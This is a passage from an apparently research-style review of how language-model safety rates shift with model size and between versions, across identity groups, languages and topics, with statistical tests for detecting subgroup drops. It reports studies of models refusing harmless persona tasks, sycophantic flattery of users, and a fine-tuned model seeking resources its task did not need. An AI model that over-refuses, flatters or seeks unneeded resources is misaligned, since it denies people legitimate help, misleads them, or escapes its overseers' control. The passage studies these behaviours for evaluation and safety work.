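| Qwen1.5 | 0.39% (7B), 17.27% (32B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.19% (7B), 0% (32B) |
| Gemma | 0.18% (2B), 0.19% (7B) |
| Gemma 2 | 2.20% (2B), 13.18% (9B), 3.80% (27B) |

The larger Qwen1.5 model refused none of these tasks when the prompt contained no persona, so adding a persona triggered the refusals. Nearly all of them came from prompts that left the form of the answer open, where the model refused 51.98% of the time. It almost never refused when the prompt asked for only a label, so a study that used only such prompts would have found no difference between the two sizes.

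The results of the two studies are compatible. The persona study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues measured refusals of harmless tasks, not how well any group is protected from harmful answers. Its finding also involves a floor effect, as Qwen2.5-32B refused nothing, so identity could not affect its refusal rate. In both studies, some of the change in disparity follows from the change in the average. The spread between groups grew in MiJaBench as the rate of safe responses rose from almost zero, and it shrank in the persona study as the rate of false refusals fell towards zero.

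The persona results have two further limits. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues detected refusals by matching opening phrases such as "I cannot", without checking a sample by hand. They also counted cases where a model declined to adopt the persona, which is different from refusing to help a user who belongs to that group.

### Gains that differ by language

Model size can also affect safety unequally across languages. In *Lingua-SafetyBench*, Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages. They call English and Chinese high-resource, meaning that training text is plentiful, and compare them with the other eight, a broad group that includes French and Spanish as well as Finnish and Norwegian.

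One study compared models of different sizes, from 2 to 8 billion parameters, within three versions of Qwen's vision-language models. In each version, the larger models gave fewer harmful answers in every language. But the proportional reduction was greater in English and Chinese than in the other languages, by 3.65 percentage points in Qwen2-VL, 6.07 in Qwen2.5-VL and 13.45 in Qwen3-VL. With a second judge model, these differences were 1.07, 6.60 and 5.49 points. English and Chinese improved more under both judges, but the size of the difference in Qwen3-VL, the newest version, depended heavily on the judge.

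A relative drop can narrow the gap between groups. The published averages for Qwen2-VL imply that, between the 2B and 7B models, harmful answers fell from about 58.7% to 53.1% in English and Chinese, and from about 55.0% to 51.7% in the other languages. The other languages improved by about 2 points less, which is a relative drop, but the gap narrowed because English and Chinese started out less safe.

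Shi and colleagues emphasise a different result, for requests where the harmful intent is in the text and the image is innocuous. On these, models gave harmful answers more often in the other eight languages than in English and Chinese, and the gap widened from 2.5 to 7.0 to 11.9 points. Those three figures compare successive versions, averaged over their sizes. Results for two much larger models show that size can have different effects in different versions:

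| Harmful answers, text-based risks | English and Chinese | Other eight languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, average of 3B and 7B | 49.65% | 56.64% | 7.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 23.67% | 26.50% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL, average of 2B, 4B and 8B | 23.79% | 35.70% | 11.9 points |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 14.33% | 34.67% | 20.3 points |

In Qwen2.5-VL, the 72B model cut harmful answers by about half, both in English and Chinese and in the other languages. In Qwen3-VL, almost all of the 32B model's improvement was in English and Chinese. The percentages for the two large models are consistent with samples of only 300 prompts in English and Chinese and 1,200 in the other languages. Chance could explain the 2.8-point gap in samples of that size, but not the 20.3-point gap.

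A model can also appear safe because it understands a language poorly. Shi and colleagues found relatively few harmful answers in Norwegian, and suggest that the models may follow Norwegian instructions poorly. When the harmful intent was in the image, some answers in less-resourced languages were safe only because the model had misread the picture. A larger model that understands such requests better may begin to answer them harmfully, which would be a real drop in safety for users of that language.

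### A drop with size in Gemma-3

The clearest drop in safety with model size is in Gemma-3. For *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated 1,768 new safety prompts and used a judge model to label the answers. The share of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% for the 1B model to 8.6% for the 4B and 15.6% for the 12B, then fell slightly to 14.5% for the 27B.

| Topic | Unsafe answers, 1B | Unsafe answers, 27B |
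|---|---|---|
| Cyber threats | 11.86% | 17.80% |
| Violence | 6.50% | 18.16% |
| Sexual content | 4.84% | 16.13% |
| Illegal activity | 6.94% | 11.02% |
| Privacy | 9.21% | 18.42% |
| Deception | 6.16% | 19.57% |
| Toxicity | 4.17% | 0.00% |
| Ethics | 4.76% | 19.05% |
| Hate | 2.68% | 6.25% |

Safety drops on eight of the nine topics and improves on toxicity, but some topics had very few prompts. The ethics figures match 1 and 4 unsafe answers out of 21, so that increase could easily be chance. The increase in unsafe answers for deception is much less likely to be chance, because its percentages imply a sample in the hundreds. Because these subgroups are topics, the results do not show whether any group of people lost more protection than another.

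Deniz and colleagues read some answers to a separate set of prompts and found that the larger model often opened with an ethical warning and then gave the harmful content. The larger model also refused fewer harmless questions that sounded risky, 0.3% compared with 3.7% for the 1B model. Greater compliance with all kinds of request could explain part of the drop, though over-refusal fell much less than unsafe answers rose.

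The change barely showed on an older, fixed set of tests, where the 1B model scored 93.3% and the 27B model 92.2%. Deniz and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, because most models already score highly on those tests. Another possible cause is that the fixed score combines seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with two that scan its output for harmful language. Across models, scores on those two tended to move in the opposite direction from scores on the new benchmark.

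The exact size of the drop is uncertain. Deniz and colleagues list the 27B model as 85.5% safe in their main results but 13.5% safe in a separate comparison of judges, and they do not explain the discrepancy. The judge comparison does not include the smaller Gemma-3 models, so it cannot confirm the trend with size. Both figures are still below the 1B model's 93.8%.

Other model families do not show the same pattern as Gemma-3. Qwen3.5 models from 4 to 122 billion parameters gave unsafe answers between 0.9% and 1.4% of the time, which is too close to zero to show much about the effect of size. Even within Gemma-3, the effect of size depends on the test. The 27B model gave more unsafe answers than the 1B model to the hate prompts in *SSP-Bench*, yet in MiJaBench resistance to hateful requests improved with size. Larger models may be better at recognising hatred in disguised requests but also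 more likely to answer plain ones, though neither study tested this.

### Why comparing sizes is not an experiment on size

All four studies compared models that developers had already released. Such models differ in more than their number of parameters, so a difference between a small and a large one may have another cause:

- **Training data.** A developer can train different sizes on different amounts or mixtures of text. A larger model may have seen more discussion of one group simply because it saw more text.
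- **Distillation.** The 1.7B model's low resistance in MiJaBench could come from the Qwen Team's use of distillation for its smaller models.
- **Version.** The four "sizes" of Llama 3 in MiJaBench come from three releases. The 1B and 3B models are Llama 3.2, the 8B is Llama 3.1 and the 70B is Llama 3.3.
- **Safety tuning.** A developer may apply different examples or more training to some sizes than to others.

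Brito and colleagues show that safety tuning can make a large difference without a change in model size. They gave the 1B Llama model further preference tuning, using pairs in which the better answer was a refusal by Gemini and the worse one was the Llama model's own harmful answer. They left every prompt about Native Americans out of this training, yet the share of those prompts that the model resisted rose from 32% to 73%. This 41-point gain is almost three times the difference between the smallest and largest Qwen-3 models. However, they tested no harmless requests, so the model may also have started refusing those.

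A controlled experiment on size would train models of several sizes on the same text, give them the same safety tuning and test them on the same prompts. It would also repeat the training from different random starting points, because two models of the same size can turn out differently. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as equal training, since a fixed amount of text gives a small model far more examples per parameter than a large one.

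Someone choosing between two released models does not need to know why their safety differs. If Gemma-3 27B answers more harmful requests about deception than Gemma-3 1B, its users face that risk whether it comes from size, data or tuning. The cause does matter for predicting how the next model will behave. The Gemma-3 results show that a developer cannot assume one size's safety rates apply to another, although Al Hasan and Biswas suggested that one snapshot is reasonably representative of its family.

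## How safety behaviour changes from one version to the next

A release can change a model's weights, system prompt, safety filters, routing and sampling settings (which control how random its answers are). Any of these changes can affect one subgroup more than the rest. For example, a new filter for weapons requests affects only that topic, and a router that sends conversations about self-harm to a different model changes the answers only for people who raise that subject.

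### What can change at a release

Filters can hide a change in the weights. Anthropic's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards, but about the same with them. Filters can also change separately from the weights. Anthropic adjusted Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards so that they blocked fewer legitimate uses than Fable 5's had at launch.

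*UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, separates system-level refusals, where the service returns an error or nothing, from model-level refusals, where the model declines in words. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* makes a similar distinction and leaves blocked requests out of its rates. Leaving them out isolates the model's own behaviour, but the resulting rates can mislead when filters change. If a stricter filter starts to catch the most blatant requests on one topic, only the milder ones reach the model, and its refusal rate on that topic may fall even though its weights haven't changed.

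The system prompt can affect a model's behaviour more than its generation does. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy, in Google's Gemini models. A short instruction to correct false premises lowered the average sycophancy score by 1.05 points on a five-point scale, while the largest difference between generations was 0.74 points. A longer instruction worked less well than the short one on seven of the eight models but better on Gemini 3.0 Flash, so the prompt that works best on one version may not work best on the next.

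Message format also affects test results. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 and Gemma answered 7 to 30 percentage points more unsafe requests when testers left out the formatting markers that these models expect around a user's message. Llama 3 was unaffected. A tester who forgot the markers would make Llama 2 look less safe than it was, and so underestimate the drop in refusals from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

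Some versions also treat users differently by design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to be more cautious with users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, and to apply stricter limits when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. A test from an ordinary adult account would miss a drop that affected only these groups.

To make two versions comparable, a tester needs to keep a record of:

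- the exact snapshot of each model and the dates of the test;
- the system prompt, the filters, the type of account and whether requests went through an app or a programming interface;
- the thinking mode, sampling settings, message format and number of tries per prompt;
- the exact prompts, the scoring rules and the snapshot of the judge model.

Keough's software could switch to a different judge when it reached a usage limit, and it did not log which judge scored each response. He found no sign of a switch in the scores, but the published data cannot rule one out.

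### Eight releases rated by people

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent the same 726 adversarial prompts to four models and later to their successors. Twenty-six red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote the prompts. Half were text only and half combined text with an image. Raters who did not know which model had written a response scored its harm from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"). They also marked default refusals, in which the model simply declined. The study collected 82,256 ratings, 12 to 16 per response.

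The percentages below are shares of all ratings, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Default refusal | Other harmless response | Mildly harmful | Moderately harmful or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 17.9% | 4.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 73.0% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12.9% | 76.5% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4% | 79.5% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.1% | 35.5% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
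| Pixtral Large | 0.8% | 44.3% | 11.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.1% | 30.2% | 7.8% | 30.9% |
| Qwen Omni | 40.0% | 26.1% | 7.0% | 26.9% |

Default refusals almost disappeared in the newer GPT and Claude models but became more common in Qwen. Ford and colleagues report that attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models, by 8 and 10 percentage points, and less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. For GPT, the direction of the change depends on how harmful a response must be to count as a successful attack. The whole increase came from responses that raters considered mildly harmful, while the share rated moderately harmful or worse fell from 15.2% to 12.7%. For Claude, both shares rose.

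The two generations also apparently had different raters, since 17 people scored the older models, 12 scored the newer ones, and the statistical analysis of refusals includes 29. If the second panel was quicker to call a response mildly harmful, some of the increase would come from the raters rather than the models. The sharp drop in GPT's refusals is harder to explain this way, because the second panel did use the default refusal label, applying it in 40% of its Qwen Omni ratings.

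The overall figures also combine two formats that changed in opposite directions. According to the study's appendix, the success rate of attacks using text alone fell from 30% for GPT-4o to 26% for GPT-5, while the rate for attacks with images rose from 9% to 27%. The main text gives much lower rates for GPT-4o, but only the appendix figures match the counts of ratings.

Ford and colleagues used 334 prompts about illegal activity, 256 about unethical behaviour and 136 about disinformation, so they could have looked for similar differences between topics. They did not publish results by topic for each version, and all their prompts were in English.

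### From flat refusals to partial answers

GPT-5 gave almost no default refusals, but about 73% of its ratings were for another kind of harmless response. This fits OpenAI's change to the training reward.

The wording of refusals in training data can by itself greatly change how often a model answers safe prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares copies of Llama-3.1-8B trained on either bare refusal statements or only the reasons for declining. With 1,024 examples, the copy trained on refusal statements answered 24% of the safe prompts in XSTest, while the copy trained on reasons answered 71%. On two sets of harmful prompts, both answered 3% or less. The copy trained on refusal statements answered fewer safe prompts as examples were added, falling from 48% with 256 examples to 16% with 2,048. Two versions can therefore be similarly unlikely to answer harmful prompts but refuse safe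 ones at very different rates.

Labels with more than two values make such a shift easier to see. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has a separate category, partial refusal, for responses that fall between compliance and refusal. If a new version moves responses from full to partial refusal, the counts for both labels will change, and a researcher can then read a sample to find out whether the partial refusals contain anything harmful. (A judge model may also mislabel a style of refusal it has rarely seen, which a later section discusses.)

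The change in style may not affect every kind of request at once. In *UniSAFE*, most of GPT-5's harmless results came from refusals, although the raters in the study by Ford and colleagues saw almost no refusals from the same model. The two studies used different tasks, and *UniSAFE* includes requests to generate images. If a new version gives partial answers on one topic but still refuses outright on others, the refusal rate will fall for that topic alone. This would look like a subgroup-specific drop in safety even if every answer were safe.

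### Sycophancy across three Gemini generations

Sycophancy differs from answering harmful requests, but it can be serious enough that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o over it in April 2025. Keough tested eight Gemini models on 350 prompts that pressed for undue agreement or praise, with no added instruction, with a short one and with a long one. A judge model scored the 8,830 responses for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal, where higher scores were worse. Without an added instruction, average sycophancy rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in generation 2.5, then fell to 2.01 in generation 3.0.

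The average for generation 3.0 is close to that for 2.0, but not every category recovered. This table shows four of the seven categories, averaged over the three conditions.

| Prompts the model refused or corrected | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands for praise | 90.0% | 79.9% | 86.6% |
| Unethical proposals | 95.7% | 93.1% | 95.8% |
| False statements backed by a claim of authority | 97.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
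| False assumptions about the world | 97.5% | 98.4% | 97.4% |

Between generations 2.5 and 3.0, sycophancy fell overall and the average of these four rates rose from 91.9% to 93.1%, but the rate for claims of authority got worse, falling by 3.5 points. The percentages match 12 failures in 315 responses for generation 2.5 and 23 in 315 for generation 3.0. If the responses were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time. The responses come from only 35 prompts, so they are not fully independent. With seven categories to check, one such result is unsurprising.

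Averaging over the three conditions also makes the change look smaller. The published rates imply that 39 of the 40 failures on these prompts, across all generations, occurred without an added instruction. In that condition, the rate fell from roughly 89% in generation 2.5 to roughly 78% in 3.0. This drop is large enough to justify a test with more prompts, though it would not be significant after correction for seven categories either.

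A refusal rate can also miss changes in how a model refuses. Whether the judge labelled a response a refusal or compliance explained only 29% of the variation in the judge's sycophancy scores. Almost 19% of responses counted as refusals or corrections but still scored 3 or more for sycophancy. One response praised the "spirit" of a user's protest against tax rules before declining to endorse the claim. A new version could become more flattering without its refusal rate changing.

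The severity scores are less reliable than the verdicts. On 73 responses that people also rated, the judge agreed well with them about whether the model had refused, but its sycophancy scores correlated with theirs at only 0.23. The five raters were a convenience sample that included Keough and three family members. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the eight models tested. An outside judge, DeepSeek V3, gave scores about half a point lower for all three generations, which suggests that the Gemini judge did not favour its own generation.

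### Reversals by topic and language

*SORRY-Bench* provides earlier examples of changes that differ by category. Xie and colleagues sent 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, to 56 models. The share of requests answered by the 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 12% in Llama 2 to 35% in Llama 3. For Google's models, the share fell from 33% for Gemini Pro to 7% for the Gemini 1.5 models.

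Advice on adult content showed a sharper reversal. Most earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused most of these requests, but GPT-4o answered most of them while still refusing every request to write sexually explicit material. Xie and colleagues connect this change to OpenAI's Model Spec of May 2024, which describes how its models should behave and allows discussion of adult topics but not erotica. Under that policy, the new answers correct an over-refusal, though a company that wanted its product to avoid the subject would see them as a drop. Each category has ten requests, so one changed answer moves that category's rate by 10 percentage points, and *SORRY-Bench* can detect reversals like this one but not small drops.

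Xie and colleagues also translated the 440 requests into five languages. Readers can use their results to compare GPT-3.5 Turbo from January 2024 with GPT-4o from May 2024, although these are separate product lines and not two versions of one model.

| Unsafe requests answered | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| English | 16% | 30% |
| French | 21% | 32% |
| Chinese | 23% | 32% |
| Tamil | 38% | 31% |
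| Marathi | 36% | 30% |
| Malayalam | 37% | 26% |

If tested only in English, GPT-4o would have appeared less safe than the older model, though it was safer in all three Indian languages. The improvement in Malayalam is too large to be explained by chance, but the one in Marathi could be due to chance.

The more recent changes in Gemma's third generation and Claude Opus 4.7, described earlier, were also concentrated in particular topics, though Gemma's overall resistance fell too.

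### What developers publish

Developers' reports now include many results by topic and some by age. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI used difficult conversations based on real traffic and measured how often the response was acceptable under its policies. OpenAI concludes that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all these evaluations. In a separate test with images, Astra did worse on hateful requests. OpenAI reports that this difference was not statistically significant, but that does not rule out a real drop.

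OpenAI also compared the two models on conversations with users under 18. This is one of the few published comparisons of successive versions for a particular group of users. Astra improved in all six categories, most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. These results do not show whether teenagers gained as much as adults, because the tests for teenagers apply stricter standards and OpenAI ran them with its under-18 protections in place, whereas it ran the main tests without system-level safeguards.

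Anthropic likewise breaks its results down by topic. Its June 2026 card has separate sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political bias and elections. In it, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 performed much like earlier models overall, but worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. It says an update to the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service, largely fixed the problem. Other companies building on these models write their own system prompts, so their users may not benefit from that fix.

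Anthropic describes Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 on harmful requests, user wellbeing, child safety and bias. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

It is difficult to follow one topic through several of these reports, because the tests keep changing:

- For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic added policy areas, replaced a few prompts and tested in English only.
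- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduces harder tests.
- For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a category for illegal drugs, split suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, and merged two child-safety categories, according to *Section 8*, a third party's summary of the card.
- OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. Its figures for older models come from their latest versions, which may differ from the ones it first released.

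Harder tests help avoid ceiling effects, but because evaluations change between reports, readers can usually compare a model only with others in the same report. If safety on one topic fell slightly at each of five releases, every report might show a difference small enough to dismiss, and no published series would show the total decline. Developers could avoid this by running a fixed set of older prompts on every version, alongside the new ones.

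Some subgroups receive less attention. OpenAI's account of its safe-completion tests for Astra doesn't break down results by language or by the group of people a request concerns. Anthropic's June card includes the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which measures whether a model's answers reflect stereotypes about social groups, not whether the model resists hateful requests about each group.

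### How much evidence concerns subgroup drops

Most of the evidence about successive versions concerns overall change. Some studies divide requests, usually by topic or type of pressure, but few of these document one category worsening while the total improved. Keough's result for claims of authority fits that pattern but could be due to chance, as could Astra's result for hateful images. Anthropic's finding on suicide and self-harm is a more convincing example of a topic-specific drop, because the company acted on it, but the model's overall safety had stayed level.

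Evidence about groups of people is weaker still. Al Hasan and Biswas's tables show increases in harmful answers between Llama versions, but these increases were smaller than the disagreement between their judges. OpenAI's results for under-18s show an improvement from one version to the next. None of these sources establishes a substantial drop for one group between two versions, but this is weak evidence that such drops are rare, because hardly anyone has published the results that would reveal them.

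## Testing a drop in a subgroup named in advance

A developer who suspects a drop in refusals for one subgroup can send the same harmful requests to both versions and check whether chance could explain the difference. In the ten-group example, version 1 refused 88 of 100 requests in every group, while version 2 refused 94 in nine groups and 70 in the tenth. Suppose the developer had named the tenth group before running version 2, perhaps because its members had complained about version 1. The calculations here assume that the judge labelled every response correctly.

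### Two hypotheses about one group

The developer can test for a drop in the tenth group's own refusal rate, or for a drop relative to the other nine groups. These are separate hypotheses and need separate calculations.

Both calculations can use log-odds. The odds of a refusal are the number of refusals divided by the number of other responses, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A refusal rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, while rates of 88% and 12% have log-odds of about +2 and −2.

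The test for a drop has three steps:

- The tenth group's log-odds were ln(88/12) = 1.992 under version 1 and ln(70/30) = 0.847 under version 2, a change of −1.145.
- The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference, is √(1/88 + 1/12 + 1/70 + 1/30) = 0.377.
- The change divided by its standard error is z = −3.04.

If the true rate had not changed, a result at least this far from zero in either direction would occur about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002).

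The test for a relative drop also uses the other groups:

- The other nine groups together went from 792 refusals in 900 to 846 in 900. Their log-odds rose by 0.759, with a standard error of 0.174.
- The tenth group's change minus theirs is −1.145 − 0.759 = −1.90.
- The standard error of this result is √(0.377² + 0.174²) = 0.415, so z is about −4.6 and p is about 0.000005.

This method, called *difference in differences*, uses the other groups' change to estimate how the tenth group would have changed if the release had affected every group alike. The result is −24 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.8.

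The relative drop has the smaller p-value here only because the other groups improved. If every group had fallen to 70, the test for a drop would still give z = −3.04, but the relative drop would be zero. In the harder case from the first section, where the tenth group rose from 88 to 89, there is no drop to test, and the relative drop of 0.66 in log-odds (z = −1.4) could easily be due to chance.

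*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) used difference in differences to compare how often models agreed to fetch a web page for a user in different languages. In four closed-weight models, the rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. The rate for harmless requests barely changed, from 95.5% to 95.3%, so the models were not simply using tools more often in Igbo. The gap between harmless and harmful requests therefore shrank by 34.5 points. The same calculation could compare two model versions instead of two languages.

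### When points and log-odds disagree

In the first section's example, the tenth group rose from 60% to 70% while the others rose from 88% to 94%. The tenth group gained 4 percentage points more than the others, but its log-odds rose by 0.44 while theirs rose by 0.76, a relative drop of 0.32. The two scales support opposite conclusions because a one-point change shifts the log-odds more near 0% or 100% than in the middle of the scale. A fall from 99% to 98% doubles the failures and lowers the log-odds by 0.70, while a fall from 60% to 59% lowers them by only 0.04.

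The choice between percentage points and log-odds depends on the question. Percentage points suit a decision about total harm, because they can be converted directly into the number of extra harmful answers a group will receive. Log-odds suit a comparison between groups that started at different levels, because a group at 98% has only 2 points left to gain. Log-odds are undefined when a group has no failures, so analysts then usually add half a response to each count or use an exact test.

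### How many groups the developer tested

If the developer planned to test only the tenth group, the usual 5% threshold applies and the 18-point drop (p ≈ 0.002) is significant. If the developer tested all ten groups, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005, and the drop is still significant. With 100 groups, the threshold is 0.0005, and the drop is no longer significant. The relative drop is significant at all three thresholds.

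A developer who looks at ten results and then tests only the worst has in effect tested all ten. The Python library *evalci* (2026) guards against this by applying its correction to every comparison between models, including those that a user might prefer to leave out. It offers two corrections:

- **Holm's method** compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer test, and so on until one fails. It limits false alarms as strictly as Bonferroni does and can detect more drops when several groups have fallen.
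- **The Benjamini-Hochberg method** limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. It suits a first screening, where the developer will check each flagged group again.

Holm's correction changed one of the conclusions in the language study. In the smaller open models, harmful answers after fetching a page were 6.7 points less common for Swahili requests than for English ones, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 12.9 points, which excludes zero. But Nawal and colleagues compared six languages with English, and after the correction the p-value was 0.10.

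A developer can also notice a drop in one set of results and then test for it with new prompts, so that the group is named in advance for the second test. Kaplan (2026) does this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on subtly harmful medical advice and first tested seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score did not change, but the model became more willing to seek resources or influence that its task did not require. Because he had picked out this behaviour after seeing the data, he wrote new questions about it. The score for this behaviour fell by about 18 points in the first test (interval 7 to 30) and by 12 points on the new questions (interval 8 to 17). Estimates commonly shrink in this way because chance has often exaggerated a real fall in the behaviour or group that looks worst in a first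 test.

### Comparing the versions prompt by prompt

The tests above treat the two versions' results as if they came from different prompts. When both versions receive the same prompts, the developer can compare them prompt by prompt, which usually makes a real drop easier to detect.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts McNemar's 1947 method to test for a drop between versions. The test uses only the prompts on which one version succeeds and the other fails (*flips*). If the new version is no worse, each flip is as likely to be an improvement as a deterioration. The test calculates how often fair coin tosses would produce at least as many deteriorations as the developer observed. It is one-sided, so it tests only for deterioration.

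We cannot tell from the tenth group's totals how many prompts switched between refusal and non-refusal. All three rows below fit a fall from 88 refusals to 70, but the strength of the evidence differs across them by a factor of about a thousand.

| Refused by version 1 only | Refused by version 2 only | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 0.000004 |
| 22 | 4 | 0.0003 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.004 |

Without pairing, the one-sided p-value is about 0.001. Pairing lowers it in the first two rows but not in the third, where version 2 fixed all of version 1's failures and introduced 30 new ones. Pairing helps when the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts. In an example from Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third.

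The gain can be larger for very similar models. If two models each answer about half the questions correctly and disagree on 10% of them, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large, according to Kübler and colleagues. They studied compressed copies of a single model, which probably resemble each other more than two releases do. They also measured accuracy rather than safety, but the test needs only a yes-or-no label for each response, and Nawal and colleagues used it to check their results for harmful requests.

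Paired evidence can be very strong. In Weidener and colleagues' tests of Claude Opus, 21 benign prompts flipped to a refusal and none flipped the other way. If the prompts were independent and flips in either direction were equally likely, all 21 would go towards refusal about once in two million tries.

Kübler and colleagues recommend removing prompts that are unlikely to flip, because prompts that never flip add to the work of testing but provide no evidence. This is riskier for safety tests. A developer would have to use earlier versions' behaviour to predict which prompts will flip, and a request that every earlier version refused could expose a new weakness.

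### Repeated answers and reworded prompts

Sampling several answers to each prompt reduces the noise from a model's varying answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Miller gives an example where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across prompts. Sampling two answers per prompt instead of one reduces the variance by a third, sampling four reduces it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

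Miller advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, just to make results steadier. In a true-or-false version of his example, a temperature of zero removes the randomness within each prompt but triples the variance between prompts. Testing at zero also means testing the model at a setting users may not have. Kübler and colleagues explain that even at zero, small numerical errors can make the same model give different answers on different hardware.

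Testing one version against itself is a simple check on all of this noise. Kaplan sampled each of 40 model set-ups twice with the same questions. On the resource-seeking questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Results also varied by up to about 3 points when he ran the same unmodified model on different server instances. A developer who sees a 3-point fall in one group should therefore find out how much that group's rate varies between repeated runs of the same version.

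Different wordings of the same prompt are not independent pieces of evidence. If a model wrongly answers one request for a racist joke, it will probably answer five paraphrases of it too. Kaplan's test had 30 questions on each of two behaviours, with six wordings of each question. Correlation between the wordings made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large as it would be with independent prompts. With a threefold increase, 180 prompts provide only as much information as 60 independent ones.

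Suppose the tenth group's 100 prompts were 20 requests in five wordings each, and the variance tripled in the same way. The standard error would grow by a factor of √3, z would change from −3.04 to −1.75, and p would rise to 0.08. The drop would still be 18 points, but the developer could no longer rule out chance.

Translations cause the same problem. Miller measured it on MGSM, a mathematics test with each question translated into many languages. Accounting for the shared questions made the standard error 1.88 times as large.

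### Resampling whole requests

Analysts can handle both repeats and paraphrases by *clustered resampling*, also known as the cluster bootstrap. Each cluster contains everything that comes from one underlying request. For two versions, the steps are:

1. Calculate the difference between the versions for each cluster, using all of its wordings and repeated answers.
2. Draw clusters at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
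3. Calculate the average difference for the drawn clusters.
4. Repeat the last two steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages forms the confidence interval.

Drawing whole clusters keeps related responses together, so the interval widens if those responses tend to agree. Kaplan drew 10,000 such samples, treating each question and its six wordings as one cluster.

Nawal and colleagues tested ten models on 296 harmful behaviours, each in seven languages. They resampled the behaviours 20,000 times, keeping all the models' results for each behaviour together, rather than counting the more than 20,000 responses as separate pieces of evidence. The smaller open models fetched pages for harmful requests at a rate 30.5 points higher in Igbo than in English, with an interval from 26.3 to 34.7. This interval describes how the result might change with different behaviours, not with different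 models. A developer comparing two particular versions needs this kind of interval, because the versions are fixed and only the prompts are a sample.

The same method suits template tests such as the one by Khorramrouz and Levy, who put 41 group names into the same 800 requests. To test for a relative drop, a developer could calculate the difference in differences for each template and resample templates. This accounts for some templates being easier to refuse than others, whichever group they name. This use of their design is only a proposal.

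Resampling cannot make up for having few clusters. Kaplan criticises an influential test of misaligned behaviour for relying on eight questions. Thousands of replies would show precisely how a model responds to those questions, but would provide only eight pieces of evidence about how it responds to anything else.

### Pulling small groups towards the average

With many small groups, some will show large falls by chance. A *hierarchical model* reduces these false alarms by assuming that the groups' true changes cluster around a common average. It then moves each group's estimate towards that average, which statisticians call *partial pooling*:

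pooled estimate = w × (group's own change) + (1 − w) × (average change)

The weight w is τ² ÷ (τ² + s²), where τ is how much true changes typically vary between groups and s is the standard error of the group's own change. A group with few prompts has a large standard error, so its own result gets less weight.

In the ten-group example, the average change is +3.6 points and the tenth group's change is −18, with a standard error of 5.6. If τ is 5 points, w is 0.44 and the pooled estimate is a fall of about 6 points. If τ is 10 points, the estimated fall is about 13 points. With only 50 prompts in the tenth group and τ at 5 points, the estimated fall would be about 2.5 points.

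Partial pooling can hide the failures developers most need to find. The usual version assumes that true changes follow a bell curve, in which a single group far below the rest is very unlikely. If a release breaks safety for one language and leaves the others alone, much of that language's fall will be treated as chance. The effect is strongest in groups with few test prompts, often the ones developers have studied least. Using a distribution that allows for outliers reduces this problem, and reporting the unpooled estimates alongside the pooled ones shows readers how much pooling changed the results. Kaplan and Nawal and colleagues estimated each behaviour or language separately, and using partial pooling for safety drops between versions remains a proposal.

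### How many prompts a test needs

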